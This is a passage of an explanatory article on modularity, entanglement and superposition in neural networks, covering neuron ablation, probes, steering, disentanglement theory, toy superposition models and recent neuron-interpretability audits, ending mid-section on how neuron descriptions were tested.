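# Modularity and disentanglement in neural networks: why capabilities entangle and how researchers try to separate them

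## What does it mean for a neural network to be modular or entangled?

A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, learns grammar, arithmetic, programming and many facts in one shared set of numbers. A network is modular to the extent that different parts do different jobs, so that changing or removing one part leaves the other jobs intact. It is entangled to the extent that changing or removing one ability also changes others. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to correct one habit of a model, or remove a dangerous skill, without harming the useful ones.

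Code and arithmetic are one example of entanglement. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) identified the neurons that respond selectively to program code in three open models and switched them off. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in ordinary English, fell by 17.3 percentage points in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 24.0 in Llama-3.2-3B and 16.0 in Mistral-7B. These figures exclude the loss from switching off the same number of neurons at random. One possible reason is that a compact core of neurons is at work whether a sum is written as symbols, as code or as a word problem, as *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) found.

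The damage depends on how researchers choose the neurons and what they test afterwards. Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, also removed code neurons from a version of Mistral 7B, stopping when accuracy on code had dropped by about a fifth. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions in elementary mathematics fell to 94% of its starting level, while accuracy in abstract algebra rose to 118%. The algebra test has only 100 questions, so a few lucky guesses could explain the rise, but performance didn't collapse on either mathematics test.

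### The parts of a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token, it carries a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the list, computes a result and adds it to the list, where all later layers can read it.

In a transformer, the design that nearly all language models use, each layer has attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer). Attention heads move information between tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, one head tends to attend to the first number in a sum and another to the second, as Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*. The MLP works on one token at a time. In its simplest form it computes

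MLP(x) = Wₒᵤₜ · σ(Wᵢₙ · x + bᵢₙ) + bₒᵤₜ

where x is the residual stream at that token. Each row of Wᵢₙ belongs to one neuron. The neuron multiplies the stream by its row, adds a constant, and passes the sum through σ, a simple function that in many models turns negative numbers into zero. The single number that comes out is the neuron's activation. The matching column of Wₒᵤₜ fixes what the neuron then adds to the stream.

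The entries of these matrices are the weights, which stay the same once training ends, while activations differ with every text. An edit to the weights is therefore permanent, whereas researchers must reapply an edit to the activations each time the network processes a text.

Training sets the weights by gradient descent. The model predicts a token, a loss L scores the prediction, and the procedure calculates how a tiny change in each weight w would affect L. It then moves each weight in the direction that lowers L: w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size. Nothing in this rule rewards keeping one skill's weights separate from another's. The usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is measured in nats, and a rise of one nat means that p has shrunk by a factor of about 2.72. In *Decodable But Not Detachable*, switching off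 2,293 neurons selective for Chinese in Mistral-7B, half a percent of the total, raised the loss by 6.09 nats, which makes the typical probability of the right token about 440 times smaller.

### Features, probes, ablation and steering

It would be convenient if each neuron or head had one job. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, review the evidence against this: single neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, so do attention heads, and some representations may span several layers. Researchers therefore describe a network in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, such as "this text is French". The common working assumption treats each feature as a direction, so that a vector of activations h is approximately a weighted sum

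h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

in which each d is a fixed direction and each f is the strength of that feature in the present text. A layer can hold more such directions than it has dimensions if they overlap slightly, an arrangement known as superposition.

A linear probe reads a feature from a model's activations. To build one for French, a researcher records the activation vector h for a few thousand sentences, labels each sentence as French or not, and fits weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive for the French ones. If the probe also works on new sentences, h contains the information in an easily readable form, but this doesn't show whether the model uses it.

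Ablation tests whether a network uses a part by switching it off, usually by setting its output to zero, and measuring what gets worse. When Bair and colleagues zeroed the two attention heads that attend to the numbers in a sum, out of 1,024 heads in the model, the GSM8K score dropped by about 35 points. Zero may be an unnatural value for a part that is normally active, so some experiments substitute its average output. The choice made little difference for the five most important mathematics heads, where zeros lowered the score by 40.6 points and averages lowered it by 36.3.

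Steering changes a feature while the model runs by adding a multiple of a direction v to the activations h: h ← h + αv. If v is the direction for past tense, then steering on "The expert announces the parameters" should push the model towards "announced". A small α may have no effect, and a very large one can degrade the text.

### Reading, changing and removing

These techniques support three separate tests: whether a probe can decode a property from the activations, whether researchers can change a behaviour without affecting anything else, and whether they can permanently remove a capability without impairing the others.

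Two neurons are enough to show that a network can pass the decoding test and fail the rest. Let c be 1 when a text is code and 0 otherwise, and let m be 1 when the text contains a calculation. Suppose the neurons have activations

n₁ = c + m and n₂ = c − m.

Both properties can be decoded perfectly, because c = (n₁ + n₂)/2 and m = (n₁ − n₂)/2. But if we switch off the first neuron, a text with both properties gives (0, 0) instead of (2, 0), the same as a text with neither. Changing a single neuron also can't steer one property alone, because adding 1 to n₁ raises the readings for both code and calculation by 0.5.

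Working with directions helps here, because adding 1 to both neurons raises the code reading by 1 without changing the calculation reading. But those are the probe's readings, and the network may use the two neurons differently. Suppose the next layer starts its arithmetic whenever n₁ reaches 1, which could easily happen if code in the training data usually involved sums. Then adding 1 to both neurons while the network processes plain prose would trigger arithmetic too.

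A clean change doesn't necessarily remove a capability. Subtracting the code direction every time the model runs may stop it from writing programs, but the weights that produced them remain, and the programs return when the subtraction stops. Similarly, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) note in *Dissecting Language Models* that training on human feedback can suppress a behaviour while adversarial prompts still bring out the underlying knowledge. They also cite evidence that when one part of a model is removed, a backup part sometimes takes over its task, so even deleting weights may remove less than it seems to.

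Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *From Isolation to Entanglement* that properties that could be decoded separately in two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, often could not be changed separately. They generated sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Linear probes detected each property well and scored at chance on the others. The researchers then steered the models by adjusting units in sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a few active units. Most of these units tracked only one property, but adjusting one tended to shift several unrelated properties in the final layer.

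### Disentangled representations and the problem of rotation

The goal of learning separate, adjustable factors predates language models. In 2013, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued that a good representation should separate the factors of variation behind the data. A disentangled representation of face pictures, for example, might have separate variables for hairstyle, eye colour and expression. The best-known attempt to learn such a representation without labels is the β-VAE, which Irina Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses each image into a few numbers and rebuilds the image from them, with a penalty that pushes the numbers towards a simple distribution, typically independent Gaussians. The β-VAE multiplies that penalty by a factor β, in the hope that a stronger penalty will make each number represent a single factor of variation.

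Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no such method can work on the data alone. The simplest case has two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, each with a standard Gaussian distribution. Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) · exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2),

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Plotted as points, the factors form a round cloud, and a round cloud looks the same after any rotation. Rotate it by 45 degrees and the new coordinates are

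z₁′ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and z₂′ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

The rotated variables z₁′ and z₂′ are again independent standard Gaussians. If one process turns z into images, another can rotate z′ back to z and produce the same images with the same probabilities. Yet each rotated variable mixes the original two, so changing z₁ alone changes both z₁′ and z₂′. Someone who sees only the images can't tell which pair is the real one.

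The theorem extends this to any set of two or more independent factors with a density, even when their cloud is not round. One can stretch each factor until it is Gaussian, rotate them together, and then undo the stretching. Infinitely many such mixtures fit the data equally well.

Every method of separation therefore needs an assumption from outside the data. This can come from labels or from sparsity, the assumption that only a few of the possible features are present in any one input. Most points in sparse data lie on or near an axis, so the data do not form a round cloud. In the two-neuron example, a text that is only code activates both neurons in the mixed version, giving (1, 1), but only one in a separated version, giving (1, 0). A method can therefore pick out one orientation by favoring few active units. If the true factors are not sparse, however, the method will still return an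 answer, which may be wrong.

The theorem doesn't rule out methods whose assumptions happen to suit the data, so Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and tuning settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers found no way to identify the well-disentangled models without the true labels.

### Measuring separation

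Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, proposed the scores now known as DCI, for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. They apply where the true factors are known. One fits a probe for each factor and records in Rᵢⱼ how much unit i contributes to predicting factor j. For a linear probe this is the absolute size of the weight. Dividing each row by its total gives shares Pᵢⱼ, and the disentanglement of unit i is

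Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ,

with logarithms to the base of the number of factors. Dᵢ is 1 if the unit serves a single factor and 0 if it serves all of them equally. The overall score averages the units, weighted by their importance. Completeness works down the columns. Dividing each column by its total gives shares Qᵢⱼ, and

Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ Qᵢⱼ log Qᵢⱼ,

now to the base of the number of units, so that Cⱼ is 1 if one unit carries the whole factor. Two units that both track French and nothing else are perfectly disentangled but incomplete. Informativeness is simply how well the probes predict.

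For the two neurons above, every entry of R is one half, so disentanglement and completeness are both 0 even though the probes make no errors. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) points out that this happens with any evenly mixed linear code. The scores also depend on the probe. Eastwood and Williams measured disentanglement on computer-drawn teapots of varying pose and colour. With linear probes, a β-VAE scored 0.66 and an ordinary VAE 0.67; with a more flexible kind of probe, the β-VAE scored 0.90 and the ordinary VAE 0.86. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) reports that different measures do not always agree on which representations are disentangled.

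DCI describes what one can read. For removal the natural measure is a damage matrix, with a row for each part that one ablates and a column for each task that one tests:

Mₚₜ = (score on task t, intact) − (score on task t, with part p ablated).

The two-neuron network can be scored this way too. Let the four kinds of text be equally common, and count a property as present when its probe reads at least one half. The damage, in percentage points of accuracy, is then:

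| Part ablated | Detecting code | Detecting calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 25 | 25 |
| Neuron 2 | 25 | 25 |
| Direction (1, 1) | 50 | 0 |
| Direction (1, −1) | 0 | 50 |

The same network looks fully entangled when we divide it into neurons but fully modular when we divide it along the right directions, so a damage matrix always depends on the division as well as the network. In large models, each row usually represents the parts that matter most for one task, as in the 46-task matrix in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026).

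Damage in two columns of the matrix doesn't necessarily mean that the two skills share anything specific. Bair and colleagues found that removing one head in Llama 3.1 8B lowered scores by 81.3 points on mathematics and 63.4 on code, but also by 37.9 on general language tests, and the model began repeating itself. That head seems to support coherent output of any kind. The matrix can also be asymmetric. In an image classifier, Pochinkov and colleagues found that removing class A could impair class B more than removing B impaired A.

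A damage matrix records the harm but doesn't explain it. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) define entanglement as the presumed cause, the sharing of representations, pathways or parameters between two domains, and test whether that sharing produces the damage. They trained six small language models on Wikipedia and, for part of the training, used a method that confines what a model learns from biology articles to a few designated weights. The longer they used it, the further apart the models' final-layer activations were for biology and other subjects. They then tried to remove biology from each model with three standard unlearning methods. With two of the methods, the most disentangled models lost about a quarter as much performance on other subjects as the most entangled one for the same amount of forgetting.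 With the third, they lost about three quarters as much, and the error ranges overlapped. The team acknowledges that the altered training may have changed more than entanglement, but the data and unlearning methods were the same for all six models.

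## Why would a network store many features in the same neurons?

One possible reason is that a network has too few neurons to give each feature its own. A language model's training text mentions far more people, places and topics than any of the model's layers has neurons, and most of them come up rarely. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use themselves as an example in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Several of them probably appear less than once in a million tokens, yet language models can identify them. A neuron reserved for one such person would be inactive nearly all the time. According to the superposition hypothesis, training instead gives rare features overlapping directions. The neurons they share become polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things, but the features rarely occur together, so the overlap does little harm.

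### A network small enough to inspect

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on tiny networks whose features they chose themselves. The input is a list x of n numbers, one for each feature. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into a shorter list h of m numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

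ReLU is the function from the previous section that turns negative numbers into zero. Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i in the hidden layer. The dot product Wᵢ · Wⱼ measures how much feature j leaks into the reading of feature i, which is called interference. Training minimises the error Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

In one experiment, the network had 20 features and five dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was present all the time, the network represented the five most important features in a dimension each and did not represent the rest. As the features became sparser, it stored extra ones in overlapping directions, at first only the less important ones. A version without the ReLU never did this, because in a linear network the interference always outweighs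 the benefit of storing extra features.

A ReLU can let a network store two features in one dimension and make errors only when both are on. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through the case where each feature is either 0 or 1. The hidden layer holds h = f₁ − f₂, and the network reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). If only one feature is on, the network recovers it exactly, and the ReLU sets the other feature's negative reading to zero. If both are on, they cancel and the network loses both. When each feature is on with probability p, independently of the other, the expected squared error is 2p². Storing f₁ alone and always reading f₂ as zero gives an error of p, so sharing the dimension gives a lower error whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.05, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without it.

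A linear readout of h explains only half the variance of either feature, no matter how rare the features are. A linear probe can therefore do badly on a feature that a single ReLU would recover almost perfectly.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks on a two-feature problem of this kind, varying the sparsity and the importance of the second feature. The best arrangement seemed to switch abruptly from ignoring a feature to storing the two in opposite directions. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind gave an exact solution for the case without a bias. He found that one of the transitions is smooth, and that two important features that are often present can also be stored in the same direction.

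### Five features in two dimensions

When five equally important features shared two dimensions and each was active 5% of the time, the best of the trained networks arranged the feature directions as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so their unit vectors have a dot product of cos 72° = 0.309. The other pairs are 144 degrees apart, with a dot product of −0.809.

The leak between neighbours is positive, so the ReLU alone can't remove it. A negative bias can, if the directions are made longer to compensate. Let every direction have a squared length of 1.447 and let every bias be −0.447. If only feature 1 is on, with value 1, the readings before the ReLU are

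- feature 1: 1.447 − 0.447 = 1
- its two neighbours: 1.447 × 0.309 − 0.447 = 0
- the other two: 1.447 × (−0.809) − 0.447 = −1.618, which the ReLU turns into 0.

The network has recovered one of five features exactly from two numbers, but this works only when the feature is at full strength. A feature with value 0.5 comes back as 0.28, and one below 0.31 comes back as 0.

The network makes errors when two features are active at once. If the features are numbered in order around the pentagon and features 1 and 3, which are not neighbours, are active, each reads 1.447 − 1.171 − 0.447 = −0.171, so the network's output shows both as absent. Feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive, receives 0.447 from each and reads 0.447 + 0.447 − 0.447 = 0.447.

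| Features switched on | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.447 | 1.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

How much this matters depends on how often features are on together. If each of the five features is on 5% of the time, independently, then none is on for 77.4% of inputs, exactly one for 20.4%, and two or more for only 2.3%. A network that gave two features their own dimensions and dropped the other three would miss at least one active feature on 14.3% of inputs. If each feature were on half the time, two or more would be on together for 81% of inputs, and the pentagon would be a poor choice.

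The pentagon also shows how sharing neurons leads to entanglement. Suppose we try to remove feature 1 by deleting everything in h that lies along its direction. When each of the other features is on alone, the two neighbours of feature 1 now read 0.86 instead of 1, and the two on the far side of the pentagon read only 0.05, so we have nearly erased them too. We could instead set the first column of W to zero, which erases feature 1 and leaves the other four unchanged. This works because each feature of the toy network has a separate, labelled input. A language model's inputs are tokens, so researchers aren't given a column for each feature.

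### Interference as a budget

Elhage and colleagues measure how much of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes the feature itself. A feature with a dimension to itself has Dᵢ = 1, each member of an opposite pair has ½, and each corner of a pentagon has ⅖. The total over all features can't exceed the number of dimensions, as Adam Scherlis and colleagues proved in 2022, so room for one feature comes at the expense of others. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the trained values clustered at a few fractions, among them ¾, ⅔, ½ and ⅖, which correspond to tetrahedra, triangles, opposite pairs and pentagons.

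Real features are rarely independent, and which ones share dimensions depends on which ones occur together. In the toy networks, features that tended to be active together took perpendicular directions when there was room, while features that never occurred together tended to take opposite directions, where the ReLU removes most of the interference. When dimensions were very scarce, two features that always appeared together merged into one direction representing their sum, and the difference between them was lost. If the features for code and calculation merged like this in a layer of a language model, no edit to that layer could change one without changing the other.

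An attacker can deliberately cause interference that would rarely happen by chance. Small changes to many inputs at once can add up to a large false reading of one feature. When the changes were limited to a tenth of the average input size, the toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to such attacks once superposition formed.

### How many directions fit into a layer?

Two dimensions make overlap look expensive, but it becomes much cheaper in a wide layer. Take vectors with d entries, each of them 1/√d or −1/√d at random, so that every vector has length 1. The dot product of two such vectors is an average of d random signs. Its typical size is 1/√d, and the probability that it exceeds ε in size is at most 2·exp(−dε²/2). Among N vectors there are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap by more than ε is below N²·exp(−dε²/2). If this is no more than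 1, some choice of vectors has no such pair at all. N can therefore be as large as

exp(dε²/4),

which grows exponentially with d. For 4,096 dimensions and overlaps of at most 0.1, the formula guarantees about 28,000 directions. For 8,192 dimensions it guarantees about 780 million, because doubling the dimensions squares the number.

The leaks add up, however. Ten active features that each overlap by 0.1 with an eleventh could, in the worst case, make it look fully present. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many on-or-off features can be active before the toy model's readout fails. If the active features are random and the directions well spread, a readout with a suitable bias can identify up to about d/log n of them with high probability, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the total number of features. If the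 readout must work for every possible combination, the limit falls to about √d, even for the most evenly spread directions. For a layer with 4,096 dimensions and a million features, these limits are roughly 300 and 64 active features, ignoring constant factors.

Exponential capacity depends on the number of active features staying fixed as the total grows. If each feature is instead active for a fixed share of inputs, adding features also increases the number active at once, and Elhage and colleagues derive a capacity that grows only in proportion to the width of the layer. Sparser features raise that capacity but don't make its growth exponential.

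### Storing features and computing with them

A network must also combine stored features into new ones, such as "this text is French and about law". If x₁ and x₂ are each 1 when their feature is present and 0 when it is absent, one neuron can combine them by computing ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which equals 1 only when both are present. At one neuron per pair, computing every pair among 1,000 features would take 499,500 neurons.

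*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to detect which pairs of features are on together, using far fewer neurons than there are pairs. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the features and subtracts 1, so it becomes active when at least two features in its subset are on. Averaging all the neurons whose subsets contain both features of a pair shows whether that pair is on. Other features will activate some of these neurons by accident, but the average stays close to the right answer if few features are active at once. *Compressed Computation* (2025) also explains that a network can reuse the same weights for unrelated calculations when few inputs are on.

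The number of neurons in this design grows only as a power of log m, where m is the number of input features. Shi and colleagues point out that for a million features the bound contains a factor of about 25 billion, so the proof doesn't give a practical size. If the inputs are also in superposition, a single layer needs about √m neurons. Errors would accumulate over a long chain of such layers, so Hänni and colleagues add layers that reduce the errors after each step, which raises the width to about m^(2/3).

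*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) gives an upper limit on how many features any design could compute. Suppose a network must be able to produce any ordered list of N chosen pairs, depending on its weights. The same N outputs can appear in N! orders, and each order needs its own setting of the weights, so the weights must hold at least log₂ N! bits, which is roughly N log N. A network with n neurons in each layer has about n² weights per layer. If the number of layers and the bits per weight are fixed, n² must be at least of the order of N log N. So n neurons can compute no more than about n²/log n features, although they can store exponentially many. A version of the argument holds even if the network makes some mistakes.

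| Task, with only a few features active at once | Neurons needed, leaving out constants | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Store N features | log N | Adler and Shavit |
| Compute all pairs of m features, each on its own input | a power of log m | Hänni and colleagues |
| Compute all pairs of m features in superposition | √m, times powers of log m | Hänni and colleagues |
| Run a deep circuit m features wide | m^(2/3), times powers of log m | Hänni and colleagues |
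| Compute any chosen list of N pairs | between √(N log N) and √N · log N | Adler and Shavit |

The third row seems to break the limit in the fifth, but Shi and colleagues explain that the two involve different tasks. There are about m²/2 pairs of m features, for which Adler and Shavit's limit would require more than m neurons, while Hänni and colleagues use about √m. The limit applies to a design that must be adjustable to any list, whereas "all pairs" is one fixed job. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes another difference between the deep constructions. Hänni and colleagues pass approximate values from layer to layer, while Adler and Shavit round them to 0 or 1 after each stage and can fit more features into the same width.

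These results show what a network could do with the right weights, but training may not find those weights. In the clearest early test, Elhage and colleagues trained 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Each absolute value normally takes two neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features without sharing. When the features were sparse enough, the network shared neurons and handled more than 20.

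Dan Braun and colleagues later trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features and got a lower error than a network that handled 50 perfectly and dropped the rest. According to Shi and colleagues, a follow-up traced this advantage to an unintended linear mixing of the features in the task, and the advantage vanished when the mixing was removed. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) then used the task without the mixing and changed the loss. With the usual squared error, the network still handled half the features and dropped the others. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes a few large mistakes much more than many small ones, it learned all 100 about equally well. Its loss was about 26 times lower than that of the best network without shared neurons. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten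 to twelve features. In every pair of features tested, moving one feature's activation pattern to the other's neurons moved the output with it. Sparsity is therefore not always enough to make a network compute with shared neurons, and the loss function can determine whether it does.

Shared computation also complicates the use of probes. Hänni and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes the combination of every pair of sparse features readable by a linear map. So a probe for "French and about law" could succeed on a network that never learned that combination and doesn't use it.

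### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A neuron can respond to several features even when its layer has enough dimensions to represent them separately. In the two-neuron network of the previous section, both neurons were polysemantic although the two features had perpendicular directions. Rotating the axes gives each of those features its own axis, which is impossible when features outnumber dimensions. Mixing features can also be useful. A network can multiply two numbers using the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, and the neurons that handle x + y will respond to both numbers.

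Features can also come to share a neuron by chance, even when the network has enough neurons for every feature. Shi and colleagues report work by Victor Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on how this can happen. When training starts from random weights, two features may lie closest to the same neuron, and pressure towards sparse activations, or noise, can then keep them there. If 1,000 features each settled on one of 10,000 neurons at random, about 50 pairs would share a neuron.

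Some features may not be single directions. Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) found that language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle in a two-dimensional plane, and do the same for the months of the year. If Monday sits at angle zero, a neuron aligned with the horizontal axis responds equally to Tuesday and Sunday, and might look polysemantic to someone looking for one concept per neuron. When the researchers replaced the activations in such a plane with those from another input, the models' answers changed on two kinds of templated question. Shi and colleagues note that the interpretation remains disputed, because correlated one-dimensional features squeezed into a small space can also form a circle.

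A network could also pack information without using directions. Elhage and colleagues describe a way to store two numbers between 0 and 1 as a single number. For example, x = 0.37 and y = 0.52 can be stored as 0.352, where the first decimal digit gives x rounded down to the nearest tenth and the remaining digits give y. They think models are unlikely to do this widely, partly because most of a network's operations are linear.

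### From toy networks to language models

The toy experiments show that gradient descent can produce superposition and under what conditions, but not how much of it a language model contains. The researchers chose the features in advance, made them sparse and fed them in separately. In a language model the features are unknown, and researchers have to estimate them with methods such as sparse autoencoders, which rely on assumptions of their own. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether a significant fraction of real features is sparse. Elhage and colleagues expect superposition to carry over to larger networks but are much less sure about the pentagons and other shapes.

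Real models provide some indirect evidence. A toy calculation by Yizhou Liu and colleagues (2025) predicts that if superposition limits performance, loss should fall in proportion to 1/m as the width m grows. In open language models, they found an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. But they treated each token as a feature and examined only the final part of the models, which turns activations into predictions, so the match provides little evidence about the earlier layers.

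According to Shi and colleagues, no one has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition and how much from rotation or chance. Some researchers argue that superposition was misdiagnosed. The cause matters for editing a network because a change of axes can separate rotated features but not overlapping ones. Even when features can be separated, a capability such as arithmetic draws on many of them across many layers, and we can't learn from a network that only copies its inputs how much of that capability would remain if one feature were removed.

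## Are individual neurons as tangled as researchers believed?

Most neurons in recent language models seem easier to describe than researchers thought a few years ago. Researchers disagree about how much easier, because the main evidence dates from October and November 2026 and much of it comes from one interpretability start-up, Goodfire. Even a neuron with a clear description may serve several capabilities, so researchers may still be unable to remove one capability alone.

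### The evidence for tangled neurons

In the best-known case, neuron 4e:55 of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, responded strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues also described a circuit in which a car detector appeared to spread its signal over a group of dog neurons. They took this for superposition, with the network storing the car feature among unrelated neurons from which later layers could recover it. Researchers at the time could make sense of only about 5% of the neurons in the last layer, according to the technology journalist 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*.

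Neurons in language models looked no easier to interpret. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) cites two results from 2023. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic scored the neurons of a one-layer language model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Steven Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used a language model to explain neurons automatically, and by their most generous measure, about 1.7% were interpretable.

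### Were the image examples misread?

Cammarata, now at Goodfire, thinks that he and Olah misread the image model. Their main tool was feature visualisation, which adjusts an artificial image until it activates a neuron as strongly as possible. As 高 explains, the training photographs contained so many cats and dogs that this process tended to add whiskers and fur. Cammarata's team changed the procedure to follow the activations that real photographs produce, and looked for images that push a neuron in the negative direction. Neuron 4e:55 then looked like a detector of V shapes. Pointed fox faces, flames, the fronts of cars and jets of water from fireboats all activated it, while balls, wheels and round faces pushed it in the negative direction.

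The "dog" neurons in the car circuit seem to detect symmetrical objects facing the camera. When the team traced the signal and ablated parts of the circuit, they found that information about a forward-facing car passes through these neurons to the circuits for classifying both cars and dogs. If the network were storing the car in superposition, a later part of the network should recover it from that particular combination of neurons. Cammarata reports that no later part does this, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

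Cammarata blames the messy late layers mainly on the design of InceptionV1, with weak tools making them look worse. Engineers later introduced design changes to help deep layers learn, and these also made 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for specific kinds.

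In a more extreme test, Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable. One responded to curves and rings, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two others responded to circles. The toy networks in the previous section used superposition only for rare features. Curves appear in nearly every photograph, so those networks give no reason to expect superposition here, which weakens this result as evidence against it.

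### How a neuron acquires odd combinations

Some neurons do respond to things with little in common. Cammarata attributes most of these cases to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns during training to respond to one thing, then to something related to it, then to something related to that. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", which contains those letters, and later "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

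Under superposition, features share a neuron because they seldom occur together, regardless of whether their meanings are related. Watching neurons during training can therefore help distinguish the two explanations. Cammarata reports that he has seen the branching pattern everywhere he has looked, including in the least readable neurons of a retrained InceptionV1. But people can find a chain of associations between almost any two things after the fact. Predicting a neuron's next offshoot before it appeared would be more convincing.

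### Counting a neuron's jobs

Cammarata's estimates for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. They count the two "poles" of each neuron separately. In many recent models, a neuron's activation is a product of two numbers:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), with SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ),

where x is the input from the residual stream and g and u are two lists of weights. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU that stays close to zero when z is very negative. The first factor therefore acts as a gate. When the gate is open, the second factor decides whether the activation is positive or negative, and so whether the neuron adds its output vector to the stream or subtracts it. Each sign is one pole.

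About 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% had two related jobs, and Cammarata's team did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Every neuron has two poles, so a neuron whose poles each have one main job may still have two different jobs. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million MLP neurons with two poles each, so 2–4% would be roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles that the team does not yet understand.

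These percentages depend on where one draws the line:

- Counting weak activations brings in more topics. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.
- The audit tool considered only the preceding text. It therefore listed "unrelated jobs" for the Titanic neuron in places where the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".
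- Similar idioms in two languages can count as one job or two.

Cammarata examined small samples more closely and, counting only strong activations, estimated that the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures is closer to 97%. He warns against treating any of these figures as precise. The change from 1.7% in 2023 to 90% in 2026 also doesn't measure progress on a single scale, because the models, tools and criteria all changed.

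### Testing the descriptions

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed the essay with more systematic tests of another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each layer of this mixture-of-experts model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The Goodfire team first measured how many activations the model needs. For each token and layer, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The loss rose by 2.9%. With a starting loss of 2 nats, that increase would lower the typical probability of the right token by about 6%. The team kept different neurons for different tokens, so 92% of the model's neurons could not simply be deleted.

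The team then traced which earlier neurons cause each neuron to activate and which later ones use its output. They grouped similar patterns of these connections into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Under this method, a neuron can respond to texts on different subjects and still have one mode if it plays the same part in the computation each time.

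Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a short description of what each one does. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways.

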